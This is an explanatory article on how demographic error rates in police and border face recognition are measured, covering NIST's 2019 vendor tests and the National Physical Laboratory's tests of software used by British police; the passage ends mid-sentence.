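# Audits of demographic error in police and border face recognition, and what they teach about evaluating frontier AI

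## How face recognition errors are counted

Face recognition software estimates how similar two photographed faces are, to help check or discover a person's identity. Border agencies use it to compare travellers with their passport photos. Police forces use it to identify suspects in camera footage or to pick wanted people out of a crowd. The software makes more mistakes on some groups of people than on others. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that the rate at which algorithms mistook one person for another often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100.

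Laboratories, academics, campaigners and courts have spent about a decade trying to measure how much error rates differ between demographic groups in the systems that police and border agencies use. To compare their figures, a reader needs to know which mistakes each of them counted and what they divided the count by. People who evaluate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, face a similar difficulty because they too look for rare failures under test conditions that differ from real use.

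### From a photo to a score

In every application, a detector first locates the face in the image, and a second component then converts the face into a template, a list of numbers that encodes what distinguishes that face from others. This second component is typically a neural network that the developer trained on photos labelled by identity. The software compares two faces by computing a similarity score from their templates. If the score reaches a set threshold, the system reports a match.

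Each vendor defines its own scale for the score, so a threshold of 0.6 in one product is not necessarily laxer than 0.9 in another. Some British police systems use a threshold of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to a 2026 briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's Office of Science and Technology. A score of 0.6 does not mean there is a 60% chance that the two photos show the same person.

The network has no built-in representation of any particular person. Grother and colleagues explain that it usually processes people whose photos were not used to train it. Every result therefore comes from comparing two photos, and the age, sex and race of the person in each can affect it. Face classification is a different task, in which the software assigns a single photo to a category, such as male or female. Error rates for classification do not apply to recognition.

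A passport gate performs a one-to-one check, comparing a photo of the traveller with the picture in the passport to decide whether they show the same person. A police database search is one-to-many. The software compares a probe image, the photo of an unknown person, with a reference database of known people. When investigators do this with a still image after an event, it is called retrospective facial recognition. In Britain, POST puts the Police National Database at over 16.5 million facial records, and the Home Office's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) reports more than 25,000 such searches a month.

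Live facial recognition is also a one-to-many search. It compares each face that passes a camera with a much smaller database, called a watchlist. After a retrospective search, a trained operator examines the results and an investigating officer then reviews any match, whereas after a live alert, an officer on the street decides whether to approach the person. Two Welsh forces also use a phone app that lets an officer photograph someone during an encounter and search for that face on the spot.

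### Two errors and one threshold

Face recognition software can link photos of two different people, which is a false positive, or fail to link two photos of the same person, which is a false negative. In one-to-one checks, the false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between two different people that the system wrongly calls a match. The false non-match rate for these checks is the share of comparisons between two photos of the same person that the system wrongly rejects.

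Each search counts once, however many comparisons it involves. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return someone. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of searches for people in the database that return the right person. The miss rate is 100% minus TPIR.

Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, reports tests of the software behind the Police National Database. The testers ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a database of about 180,000 photos. With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 searches, a true positive identification rate (TPIR) of 99.91%. At a threshold of 0.9, the TPIR fell to 91.9%, but none of the 3,914 searches for people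 who were not in the database returned anyone.

A system without a threshold returns a fixed number of the most similar photos, whoever the probe image shows. Its FPIR is therefore 100%, as Grother and colleagues point out, and avoiding a false identification then depends on the person who reviews the list. The Home Office factsheet reports a TPIR, a 99% success rate for searches of the Police National Database "if a correct match was on the database". This figure doesn't cover searches for people who were never in the database, where every candidate is an innocent person unconnected to the case.

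The more harmful error depends on the use. At a passport gate, a false non-match usually means the traveller has to try again, while a false match lets an impostor through. In a police search, a false negative means police lose a lead, and a false positive can result in a false accusation.

Almost all systems apply one threshold to everybody, so a fair comparison of groups has to do the same. Suppose a threshold produces a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 for group A and 1 in 1,000 for group B. If a researcher sets a stricter threshold for group B to equalize the false match rates, and then compares only the misses, the results will leave out the hundredfold gap that people would face in real use. Grother and colleagues complain that most academic studies compare groups this way.

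### Why the size of the database matters

A false match rate describes one comparison, and a search may involve millions. If a single comparison avoids a false match with probability 1 − FMR, then N independent comparisons all avoid one with probability (1 − FMR)^N. The chance that at least one goes wrong is what remains:

FPIR ≈ 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

With a false match rate of one in a million and a watchlist of 10,000 photos, about 1% of searches for people who are not on it would still return someone. With 180,000 photos, the figure is about 16%. With the 16.5 million records of the Police National Database, practically every such search would return at least one wrong person, and the average would be 16 or 17. The formula can also be used to calculate the false match rate from the false alert rate. The Home Office factsheet gives a worst-case false alert rate of 1 in 6,000 for the live system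 with a watchlist of 10,000, which corresponds to a false match rate of roughly one in 60 million.

The approximation comes from ISO/IEC 19795-1, the international standard for such tests (*Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting*, 2021). The full version has a further factor for probe images from which the software cannot extract a template. The approximation assumes that the comparisons are independent, which they never quite are. The 180,000 photos in the NPL test came from about 116,000 people, and a probe image that resembles one photo of a man tends to resemble his others. When false matches cluster in the same searches, fewer searches are affected, so the true FPIR is lower than the formula predicts.

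The false match rate can be much higher for pairs of people born in the same country than for pairs from distant countries. A tester who measures the rate on random pairs will therefore underestimate it for a database full of people similar to the suspect.

Some products use a fast search that skips most of the database, or adjust each score based on the others, so they do not make N separate comparisons. With these products, the FPIR can stay constant as the database grows, but misses increase because lookalikes displace the right person. ISO/IEC therefore allows the formula only where the tester has checked it against actual search results. In the standard's example, with databases of 16,000 to 691,282 people, the formula held approximately. It is a good guide to the direction and rough size of the effect, but it does not replace measurement.

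### The same mistakes as a share of faces and of alerts

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a live camera and 20 of them are on the watchlist. The system has a TPIR of 90%, close to the 89% the Home Office quotes, and an FPIR of 1 in 6,000, the Home Office's worst-case figure.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the watchlist | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Not on the watchlist | about 17 | about 99,963 | 99,980 |
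| Total | about 35 | about 99,965 | 100,000 |

The false alerts amount to 0.017% of the faces, which is the figure a passer-by needs to judge the risk of a wrongful stop. They also make up nearly half of the alerts, which is more useful to an officer who has just received one.

The second percentage depends on how many wanted people walk past the camera as well as on the software. If 200 had walked past instead of 20, the same system would have produced 180 true alerts and the same 17 false ones, and fewer than one alert in ten would have been wrong. With only two, about nine in ten would have been wrong. A force can therefore improve this percentage without changing the algorithm, by placing the camera where more wanted people pass or by adding people likely to be there to the watchlist, though a longer list also raises the FPIR.

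Published results from real deployments look much better than the example. The Home Office describes the false alert rate in practice as far better than 1 in 6,000. For the Metropolitan Police in 2024–25, POST reports that 2,067 of 2,077 live alerts were true, and that the false positive rate was 0.0003%. The ten false alerts are about 0.5% of all alerts. The false positive rate counts the same ten errors but divides them by the number of faces scanned, by implication a little over three million, so it is some 1,600 times smaller.

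### Differences between groups

A demographic differential is a gap in an error rate between groups defined by race, sex or age. It can be expressed as the ratio of two groups' rates or as the difference between them. These can give very different impressions. When NPL set the threshold at 0.8, the FPIR was 0.04% for White subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects, a ratio of about 140 and a difference of about 5.5 percentage points.

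Ratios become unstable when the lower rate is close to zero. If the rate for White subjects had been 0.08%, which in a test of this size could mean one or two more errors, the ratio would have halved and the difference would hardly have changed. Differences, however, can hide large relative gaps when both rates are low. Rates of 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 600,000 differ by less than 0.02 percentage points, yet members of the first group face a hundred times the risk.

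A ratio also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. If the system finds 98.5% of one group and 97% of another, the hit rates are almost equal, but the second group's miss rate is twice as high. Grother and colleagues prefer miss rates because readers stop noticing differences between numbers close to 100. The newest part of the international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10, *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2024), includes both the ratio and the difference. For more than two groups, it has two other measures, one that compares the largest error rate with the geometric mean and one based on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality.

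Differentials change with the threshold. One group's photos may produce higher similarity scores than another's, but this has no practical effect if the scores stay below the threshold. A differential therefore describes a configuration, meaning the version, settings, surrounding software and human procedure with which an agency runs the system, and a figure for "the algorithm" alone is incomplete. In the NPL test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 removed every false positive, which eliminated the observed gap in FPIR between Black and White subjects. How reliable that result is depends on the sample size.

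### What a test without errors can prove

If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a tester who sees no errors can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, 300 trials without an error are still consistent with a true error rate of 1%.

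The 3,914 searches at threshold 0.9 produced no false positives, so the rule gives an upper limit of about 0.08%, or 1 in 1,300. But the 3,914 probe images showed only 401 people, and ISO/IEC notes that ten photos of each of 100 people provide less certainty than one photo of each of 1,000. The most cautious approach is to count people instead of photos, which raises the limit to about 0.75% for the whole test and 5% for the 60 Black women in it, the group with the highest FPIR at 0.8. The defensible limit lies somewhere between the figures based on photos and those based on people, so the result is a good deal weaker than "no false positives" suggests.

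Measuring an error rate takes many more trials than putting an upper limit on it. The standard's rule of thumb is that a tester must observe 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true rate lies within 30% of the measured one. At an FPIR of 1 in 6,000, that takes about 180,000 searches, or over a million for six demographic groups. Testers therefore often look for differences between groups at a laxer threshold than the police use, where errors are common enough to compare. NPL notes that variation may be easier to observe outside the normal settings. However, the size of a gap at the laxer threshold does not show how large it is at the one the police use. A finding of "no statistically significant difference" may mean either that the system treats all groups alike or that the test produced too few errors to tell.

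### Kinds of test, audit and assurance

ISO/IEC distinguishes three types of evaluation. A technology evaluation runs algorithms on stored images. It can be very large, and anyone with the same images can repeat it, but it involves no camera, crowd or operator. NPL tested the police database software this way. NPL (2026) also tested a live face recognition product, Corsight's Apollo 4, this way, using photos that the Metropolitan Police had collected in 2022. A product described as "live" may therefore not have been tested on a street.

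A scenario evaluation tests a complete system in a staged setting, such as a mock checkpoint, with volunteers whose identities the testers know. Others can repeat it only as far as they can recreate the conditions. An operational evaluation measures a system in real use, with the real population. It comes closest to what the public wants to know, but its errors are the hardest to count, because if a wanted man walks past the camera and no alert follows, usually no one learns of the miss.

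All three measure technical performance. The standard leaves out security, safety, privacy and the human factors of use, which are covered by two wider terms, audit and assurance. An audit is an examination by someone other than the developer or operator, against a stated standard or question. It may measure how often a system errs on each group, or check whether an agency trained its staff and kept its records. Only the first kind can find a demographic differential. Assurance is checked evidence that justifies confidence in a system for a stated use.

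The last words of that definition matter most, because a vendor's good result in a public test is evidence about only one version of an algorithm on one set of photos. Grother and colleagues, who run the best-known of those tests, say that the owner of each system is responsible for knowing its algorithm, and they advise owners to measure it on their own operational images.

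## Vendor tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology

NIST runs the best-known public test of face recognition and now also evaluates frontier AI models. The test measures how well a developer's software performs on photos the developer has never seen. Arguments about bias still often start from NIST's 2019 study of demographic differentials, by Grother and colleagues, which people on opposite sides cite.

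### How the test works

According to NIST, the programme was called the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) from 1999 to July 2023, when it split into two. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) covers recognition, and the other covers tasks such as estimating age.

Participation is voluntary. A company or university sends NIST a compiled program, which NIST runs as a black box, without retraining or adjusting it. The program returns a similarity score for each pair of photos, or a list of candidates for each search. The testers randomly mix pairs showing the same person with pairs showing different people, so the software cannot use their order to predict which pairs match. If the software fails to produce a template from a photo, the comparison gets a similarity score of zero, so a developer cannot reduce its misses by rejecting difficult photos.

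NIST then publishes the error rates under the developer's name and a version number, as in "yitu-003". Developers agree to publication when they enter. Since *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017), NIST has issued new editions of the one-to-one report as algorithms and datasets arrive. By February 2023, the one-to-many test had reached its twenty-first update and covered more than 300 algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*.

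### The photos in the 2019 study

Grother and colleagues tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The photos came from four collections that US agencies had built up in their ordinary work.

| Collection | Quality | Information on origin | Main use in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police mugshots | High | Race | One-to-one checks and all searches |
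| Applications for immigration benefits | High | Country of birth | False matches within and between countries |
| Visa photos | High | Country of birth | False matches by age |
| Border crossing photos | Lower | Country of birth | Misses |

The experiments used very different numbers of photos from these collections. An annex to the study, NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), describes one-to-one tests on 8.2 million mugshots. The comparison of countries used about 884,000 application photos.

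Only the mugshots came with a race label. For the other photos, Grother and colleagues used country of birth as a stand-in and limited the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration. They sorted these into seven regions, some of them broad. "South Asia", for example, includes Iran and Iraq. They did not measure skin tone because they reasoned that software for estimating it might also have demographic differentials. They also did not try to explain the gaps they found, so the study does not show whether a gap comes from the training data, the shape of faces or something else.

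### False matches in one-to-one checks

For each algorithm, the testers chose a threshold at which about 3 in 100,000 comparisons of different people's mugshots produced a false match. They then applied that threshold to 195 billion comparisons of application photos. An unbiased algorithm would have had a false match rate near 3 in 100,000 for every country.

Few did. The table shows two algorithms, one from Imperial College London and one from the Chinese company Yitu. Each figure is the false match rate when the algorithm compared men aged 35 to 50 with other men in that age group from the same country.

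| Country of birth | Imperial (imperial-002) | Yitu (yitu-003) |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 31,000 |
| China | 1 in 980 | 1 in 34,000 |
| Nigeria | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 9,100 |
| Somalia | 1 in 150 | 1 in 400 |

Imperial's algorithm confused two Somali men about 200 times as often as two Polish men. For Somali women of the same age, the rate was about 1 in 20. The Somali figures were so high that the researchers suspected mislabelled photos. They rejected that explanation partly because the algorithm also often confused Somalis with Ethiopians, and the same person is unlikely to appear in the files under two nationalities. Many Somali women wore headdresses that left only the face visible, but the men almost never did.

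Imperial's results follow the general pattern. Across most algorithms, false match rates were highest for people from East Africa, West Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Among the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates, and rates were also elevated for African Americans and Asians. Women's rates were typically two to five times men's, a smaller effect than race had. Children and old people also produced more false matches than middle-aged adults. Grother and colleagues compare a hundredfold increase in the false match rate to replacing a four-digit PIN with a two-digit one.

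Suppose an agency's policy allows one false match in 5,000, and its software achieves this for group A but makes one in 1,000 for group B. The agency can raise the threshold until group B also meets the policy, but the gate will then wrongly reject more people from both groups. Separate thresholds would avoid this in principle, but impostors at a border could learn which passports come with the lenient threshold and steal those. Grother and colleagues therefore discount the idea and put more hope in better algorithms, or in combining face and iris recognition.

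### The exception among Chinese developers

Yitu's false match rate for Chinese men was close to its rate for Polish men. Algorithms from Megvii, Hikvision, Dahua and a few other Chinese developers also had no elevated false match rate on Chinese faces. This is probably the study's most useful finding for engineers, because it means a high rate for East Asian faces is not inevitable.

Training data are the obvious possible explanation. Yitu reported in 2017 that it trained on roughly a billion photos of Chinese nationals. When NIST released the study, Grother called the results an "encouraging sign" that more diverse training data might produce more equitable outcomes, but stressed that the study did not examine causes.

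The evidence for that explanation is suggestive at best. Algorithms from three other Chinese developers, Alphaface, Deepglint and SenseTime, were among the more accurate but still had elevated rates across East Asia. The few algorithms that NIST believed came from India and Bangladesh did no better on South Asian faces. A developer's location is also a crude guide to its training data, which NIST did not have.

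### Misses depend more on the photo

Gaps in false negatives were much smaller, usually below a factor of three, and the groups most affected differed between sets of photos. In the mugshots, the software missed Asian and American Indian people most often and Black people least often. In the border crossing photos, it missed people born in Africa and the Caribbean more often than others.

The most likely reason is the way the photos were taken. Police take mugshots under a standard that the FBI commissioned in the 1990s, which explicitly addresses lighting for both dark and light skin. Border cameras have to take photos quickly, in whatever light is available. The low miss rate for Black people in the mugshots may also be due to the time between photos. Faces change with age, and Grother and colleagues had not yet checked whether the time between each person's two photos was the same for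 all groups.

The choice of algorithm often affected miss rates more than the person's group did, with rates ranging from below 0.5% to above 10% across algorithms. With an accurate algorithm and good photos, misses were so rare that differences between groups were hard to measure. Better cameras can therefore greatly reduce missed matches, but they cannot be relied on to remove false matches, which varied widely between groups even in high-quality portraits.

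### Searches of mugshot databases

Police searches are one-to-many, and the study was the first to measure demographic differentials in such searches. Its evidence on them is much narrower than its evidence on one-to-one checks. The one-to-many tests used only mugshots, and the main trials covered only Black and White adults aged about 20 to 40.

The annex on these trials, NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), describes three databases. The first held 800,000 Black men and 800,000 White men, the second 800,000 White men and 800,000 White women, and the third 500,000 Black men and 500,000 Black women. For each group, the testers ran 100,000 searches for people who were not in the database.

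With many algorithms, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for Black women was about ten times the rate for Black men at the same threshold. NIST reported in its press release that African American women had higher false positive rates on a database of 1.6 million mugshots, but the trial that compared Black women with Black men used a database of one million people. The release may refer to separate searches for Asian, Black and White men and women in mixed databases of 1.6 million and 12 million people, but the charts for those searches show similarity scores, not error rates.

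The difference in size matters little for the finding, but the make-up of the databases matters for applying it. The trial compared each Black woman's photo with those of half a million others of the same race, sex and age range. The more Black women a police database contains, the more chances there are of confusion. The researchers designed the trials to isolate one factor at a time, not to imitate any real system. None of the three trials put Black and White women in the same database, so they do not compare the error rates of these two groups under the same conditions.

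Grother and colleagues detected no demographic differential in false positives in search algorithms from Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and RealNetworks. On many measures, NEC's was the most accurate algorithm they had tested. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) of these algorithms also stayed roughly constant as the database grew, which suggests that they may adjust their scores using the rest of the database, which a one-to-one check of two photos doesn't have. If a probe image resembles thousands of people unusually closely, the software can lower all of that image's scores.

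This improvement disappears when an investigator works without a threshold, because the software returns the same number of candidates for every probe image. The scores can still differ by demographic group. Many algorithms give wrong candidates higher scores when the probe image shows a Black woman, and an investigator who sees those scores may find the candidates more convincing.

Strict thresholds cause more missed matches. When the testers set the threshold of Imperial's search algorithm so that only one search in 10,000 returned a wrong person, the algorithm missed about half the people who were in the database. One reason the threshold had to be so high is that a database covering a few percent of American adults will contain twins and siblings, whose faces can produce very high scores.

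### Summarizing many groups in one number

The 2019 study came with more than 1,200 pages of charts, far too many for a buyer who wants to compare products. In July 2022 NIST published a further report, *Summarizing Demographic Differentials* (NISTIR 8429). NIST's regularly updated web page, *FRTE Demographics*, now gives draft summary measures for each one-to-one algorithm.

For false matches, NIST divides people into 50 groups by region of birth, age and sex, and compares each person only with others in the same group. The simplest measure on the page is the worst group's false match rate divided by the best group's. Others divide the worst rate by the arithmetic or geometric mean of the groups' rates. Another, a version of the Gini coefficient, divides the average difference between groups' rates by the average rate.

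These measures behave differently. Suppose a tester runs a million comparisons for each of four groups. Three groups produce 30, 60 and 120 false matches, and the fourth produces none, one or two, depending on chance.

| Measure | Best group has 0 | Best group has 1 | Best group has 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst ÷ best | undefined | 120 | 60 |
| Worst ÷ geometric mean | undefined | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Worst ÷ arithmetic mean | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
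| Gini coefficient, as NIST defines it | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

One extra error in a million comparisons for the best group halves the ratio of worst to best, even though the worst group's error rate hasn't changed. The problem grows with 50 groups, because the group with the lowest measured rate is likely to be lowest partly by chance. The ratio of worst to arithmetic mean is more stable but less sensitive, because it can't exceed the number of groups and a very high error rate in one group also raises the mean.

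None of these measures changes if every group's error rate rises tenfold, so the page also lists the best and worst rates. It gives ratios for specific comparisons too, such as East Africans with Eastern Europeans, or women with men. These ratios average over many smaller groups, so a single lucky result affects them less.

### What has changed since 2019

The main change is that developers now have a public reason to care about false positive gaps. NIST had been giving developers of one-to-one algorithms data on demographic differentials since 2017. But Grother and colleagues acknowledged that the test mainly gave developers an incentive to reduce misses overall, and they planned to report results in a way that would encourage equal false positive rates. The web page does this by listing each algorithm's differentials next to its accuracy, in tables NIST last updated in March 2025.

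At least one vendor has responded by competing on demographic error rates. In 2022 Idemia announced that its algorithm Idemia-009 had near-identical false match rates across demographic groups and was the fairest of the 100 most accurate algorithms, as reported in Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms in latest NIST*. This was a one-to-one algorithm, so it could not use a database to even out its scores. If the company's account is right, near-equal rates are possible in passport checks as well as in searches. The announcement does not show that other vendors have achieved the same.

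Vendors' headline results for searches are less informative. In 2023 Biometric Update reported that Idemia had correctly matched 99.88% of 12 million faces in a mugshot test. That hit rate doesn't measure false positives or accuracy for any particular group. In August 2026 the company was advertising first place in most one-to-many scenarios, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026).

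Accuracy has clearly improved. In slides with data up to 2026, Grother describes "broad durable gains" and plots nine years of falling error rates for one US developer, Rank One Computing. Better accuracy should shrink the gaps in misses between demographic groups, since fewer errors leave less room for differences. The benefit for false matches is less certain, because NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give the same overall false match rate. A more accurate algorithm can therefore have fewer misses and still distribute its false matches just as unevenly across groups.

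NIST did not explain the causes of demographic differences in its 2019 study, but it now says on its web page that false positive gaps can arise when the training images include too few people from a group.

### Two readings of the same study

The dispute over the study began within weeks. In January 2020 Michael McLaughlin and Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, published *The Critics Were Wrong*. According to its subtitle, the best algorithms are "neither racist nor sexist". The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body, cited the article in an analysis the following month. Critics emphasized how common the gaps were among the other algorithms, and doubted that better software would be enough. For example, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* attributes the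 harms both to technical errors and to the ways people use the systems.

Part of the study supports the industry's reading. Six developers submitted search algorithms with no detectable demographic gap in false positives, and NIST noted that the most equitable search algorithms were also among the most accurate. A police force buys one algorithm, so the average across all 189 matters little to it. Grother and colleagues did not calculate averages across algorithms, which they compared to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami.

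But the subtitle goes far beyond this. High accuracy did not guarantee small gaps in one-to-one checks. Imperial's and Yitu's algorithms were both among the more accurate, yet Yitu's confused Somali men nearly 80 times as often as Polish men. Whether a gap is "undetectable" also depends on the size of the test. At the strictest threshold marked in the charts, 100,000 searches produce about 30 false positives for White men. Another group could have 45, one and a half times as many, and the difference might still be due to chance. A tenfold gap would have been obvious, so the result rules out gaps as large as those other algorithms showed for Black women.

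Grother and colleagues found demographic gaps in most of the algorithms, as critics say. The most quoted figure, 10 to 100 times, describes differences in false matches, not in how often the software fails to recognize Black people. It comes from one-to-one checks, so critics are wrong to apply it to police searches. The comparable result for searches is the roughly tenfold gap between Black women and Black men, which did not appear in every algorithm.

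A city council cannot tell from either reading whether its own police force has a problem, because it would have to know which version of the software the force runs and at what threshold.

### What the tests leave out

Participation is voluntary, and developers choose which version to submit. NIST tests algorithms, not the finished products built around them. Some entries are prototypes that never go on sale, and customers may keep using an old version for years after a better one has topped the rankings. Grother's slides list the use of legacy algorithms as a risk, and Britain's police database is an example.

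An agency's photos may also be much worse than NIST's. The 2019 study included no images from the internet or surveillance video. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes the low error rates in its searches to "mostly excellent" mugshots, taken of cooperative subjects with an attendant present. NIST (2021) removed unsuitable images from its test sets, including profile views, faces on T-shirts and tattoos of faces, which lowered the miss rates of all algorithms. Removing these images makes comparisons between developers fairer, but a police database may still contain such images.

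In 2019 Darrell West of the Brookings Institution objected that results from standard-quality photos do not carry over to everyday scenarios. Grother and colleagues replied that they had found elevated false positives even in good photos, and had measured misses on lower-quality border crossing photos. Their reply is a fair defence of the finding that gaps exist, but it does not help an agency estimate how large the gaps are on its own images.

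A threshold set on one kind of photo may not produce the same false match rate on another. SenseTime's algorithm had a far higher false match rate on application photos than on the mugshots the testers had used to set its threshold, although both sets were well-lit portraits. An agency that adopts a vendor's recommended setting without testing it on its own photos could also get more false matches than it expects, and not notice.

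The test also stops when the software returns its result. In a police search, a person then decides whether any of the candidates is the suspect. Grother and colleagues treat this step as outside their scope, but they cite research showing that people vary widely in their ability to match faces and that their accuracy can depend on their own race and that of the person in the photo. A system could therefore misidentify some groups more often than others even if its algorithm had no measurable gap between groups.

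## Laboratory tests of the systems British police use

Since 2022, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) has tested specific versions of software from NEC, Cognitec, Idemia and Corsight for the police and the Home Office, at a range of thresholds. These tests reflect British police practice much more closely than NIST's do, but they use about 400 recruited people instead of millions.

### The people and the photos

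The data come from a project for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. In July and August 2022, NPL photographed volunteers near live camera deployments in London and Cardiff. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, explains that the adults came from agencies that supply acting extras and the under-18s were police cadets. He used the volunteers' images to test NEC's software, and NPL has reused them for each later product. The later tests had 401 subjects: 98 Asian, 111 Black, 168 White and 24 of mixed or other ethnicity.

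The Metropolitan Police supplied about 180,000 custody photos, which police take of people they detain, so that the software would have many people to confuse with the test subjects. The set has roughly 30,000 photos each of Asian women, Asian men, Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Real police databases are far less balanced, but the balance here stops a group from having more false matches simply because the database contains more of its members.

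For the tests on still images, each subject posed for a custody-style portrait and less formal photos, including selfies. The 3,513 searches for people in the database give the true positive identification rate (TPIR), and the 3,914 searches for people not in it give the false positive identification rate (FPIR). Each person appears in about ten searches of each kind, which matters a lot when errors are few.

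### The Police National Database algorithm

The software that searches the Police National Database is Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID, version 5.5. NPL tested it at a range of thresholds.

| Threshold | TPIR, everyone | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, Black women | FPIR, White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 8.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
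| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 adds less than one percentage point to the share of people in the database whom the system finds, but produces twelve times as many false positives.

According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test, the algorithm returned the right person in over 99% of searches at the police's operational setting. In NPL's results, that hit rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, or to no threshold, and at those settings false positives were common and very unequal. The department's claim that the bias occurs "in a limited set of circumstances" is therefore hard to accept. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police chiefs raised the threshold but reversed the change after forces lobbied against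 it.

The next table gives the results by group. The standard error indicates how much a rate would typically vary by chance if NPL recruited different people from the same group.

| Group | People | FPIR at 0.80 | Standard error | TPIR at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Asian | 98 | 4.0% | 1.1% | 97.9% |
| Asian women | 53 | 3.0% | 0.9% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 45 | 5.3% | 2.2% | 99.0% |
| All Black | 111 | 5.5% | 1.5% | 86.9% |
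| Black women | 60 | 9.9% | 2.6% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 51 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 83.0% |
| All White | 168 | 0.04% | 0.04% | 91.3% |
| White women | 82 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 86 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.5% |

Nearly all of the false positives behind the 5.5% rate for Black subjects came from searches for women. Black men had a lower rate than Asian men or women. NIST had found a similar gap between Black women and Black men in many search algorithms. The FPIR also differed by age, at 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

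At a threshold of 0.90 the false positives disappear, but the software misses 17% of Black men and only 1% of Asian men. With a stricter threshold, police would therefore lose more leads when the suspect is a Black man.

### One false match among White subjects

The White group's rate and its standard error are both 0.04%. NPL calculates an error rate for each person and averages these rates over the group. If only one person in a group has any errors, the standard error of that average equals the average. So a single person accounts for the whole White rate, and the size of that rate implies that this person had only one false match.

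The ratio between Black and White subjects, about 140, is therefore very imprecise. If errors are independent, one observed error is consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 0.22%. The ratio would be 25 at a rate of 0.22% and in the thousands at a rate near zero.

The "140 times" figure should be quoted with its margin of error, but the difference in percentage points between Black and White subjects is much more certain, because the Asian and Black rates are based on roughly a hundred false positives. That difference is large, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5 to 8.4 percentage points. NPL calculated that a gap as large as the one between White subjects and the other two groups would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

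### Who the police search for

In a retrospective search, a false positive mainly affects someone in the database, whom the police may treat as a suspect. NPL therefore also examined whose photos the software wrongly returned. Most wrong candidates have the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the probe image, so which groups are wrongly returned depends on whom the police search for.

The table below applies this to 1,000 searches for people who are not in the database, at a threshold of 0.70. It divides the searches first equally among the six groups, then in proportion to the arrest figures NPL used.

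| Group in the probe image | FPIR at 0.70 | False positives, equal mix | Share of arrests | False positives, arrest mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 48.0% | 80 | 0.7% | 3 |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 64 | 7.2% | 28 |
| Black women | 71.6% | 119 | 1.0% | 7 |
| Black men | 26.8% | 45 | 8.6% | 23 |
| White women | 14.9% | 25 | 13.3% | 20 |
| White men | 8.4% | 14 | 69.2% | 58 |
| Total | | 347 | 100% | 139 |

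White men go from the fewest false positives to the most, even though the algorithm is the same in both cases. NPL found the same shift when it counted the people returned instead of the people searched for. Black women's share of the wrong top candidates fell from 37% to 9%, while White men's rose from 4% to 29%. NPL concluded that who is in the probe images "can have a larger effect on equitability than algorithmic bias".

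That is true of the totals, but it doesn't make the algorithm fair, because each search for a Black woman is still more than eight times as likely to return a wrong person as a search for a White man. Black people are 4% of the population of England and Wales, but with the arrest mix they are about 10% of those searched for and 25% of the wrong top candidates.

Arrests are also only a stand-in for searches. In 2025, 24% of the people South Wales Police officers chose to check with the force's phone app were from ethnic minorities, compared with 11% of those arrested and 7% of the local population, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The figures cover only 271 people and a different kind of search, but they suggest arrest data can understate how often the police search for minorities.

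NPL changed the mix of probe images in this exercise and left the database balanced. With NEC's software, Mansfield had instead adjusted the results to a watchlist of 10,000 people with the same demographic make-up as the Metropolitan Police's arrests. At a lenient threshold, he estimated an FPIR of 1 in 920 for Black women, about 1 in 1,000 for Black men and for Asian men, and 1 in 5,800 for White men. Such a list contains few Black women, so a Black woman has few lookalikes on it. A force needs to know the make-up of both its searches and its database to work out who its errors will affect.

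### From 180,000 photos to 19 million

The Police National Database contains about 19 million custody photos, according to the Home Office's summary, or about 105 times as many as the test. If each extra photo adds the same independent chance of a false match, then the FPIR at a threshold of 0.80 becomes:

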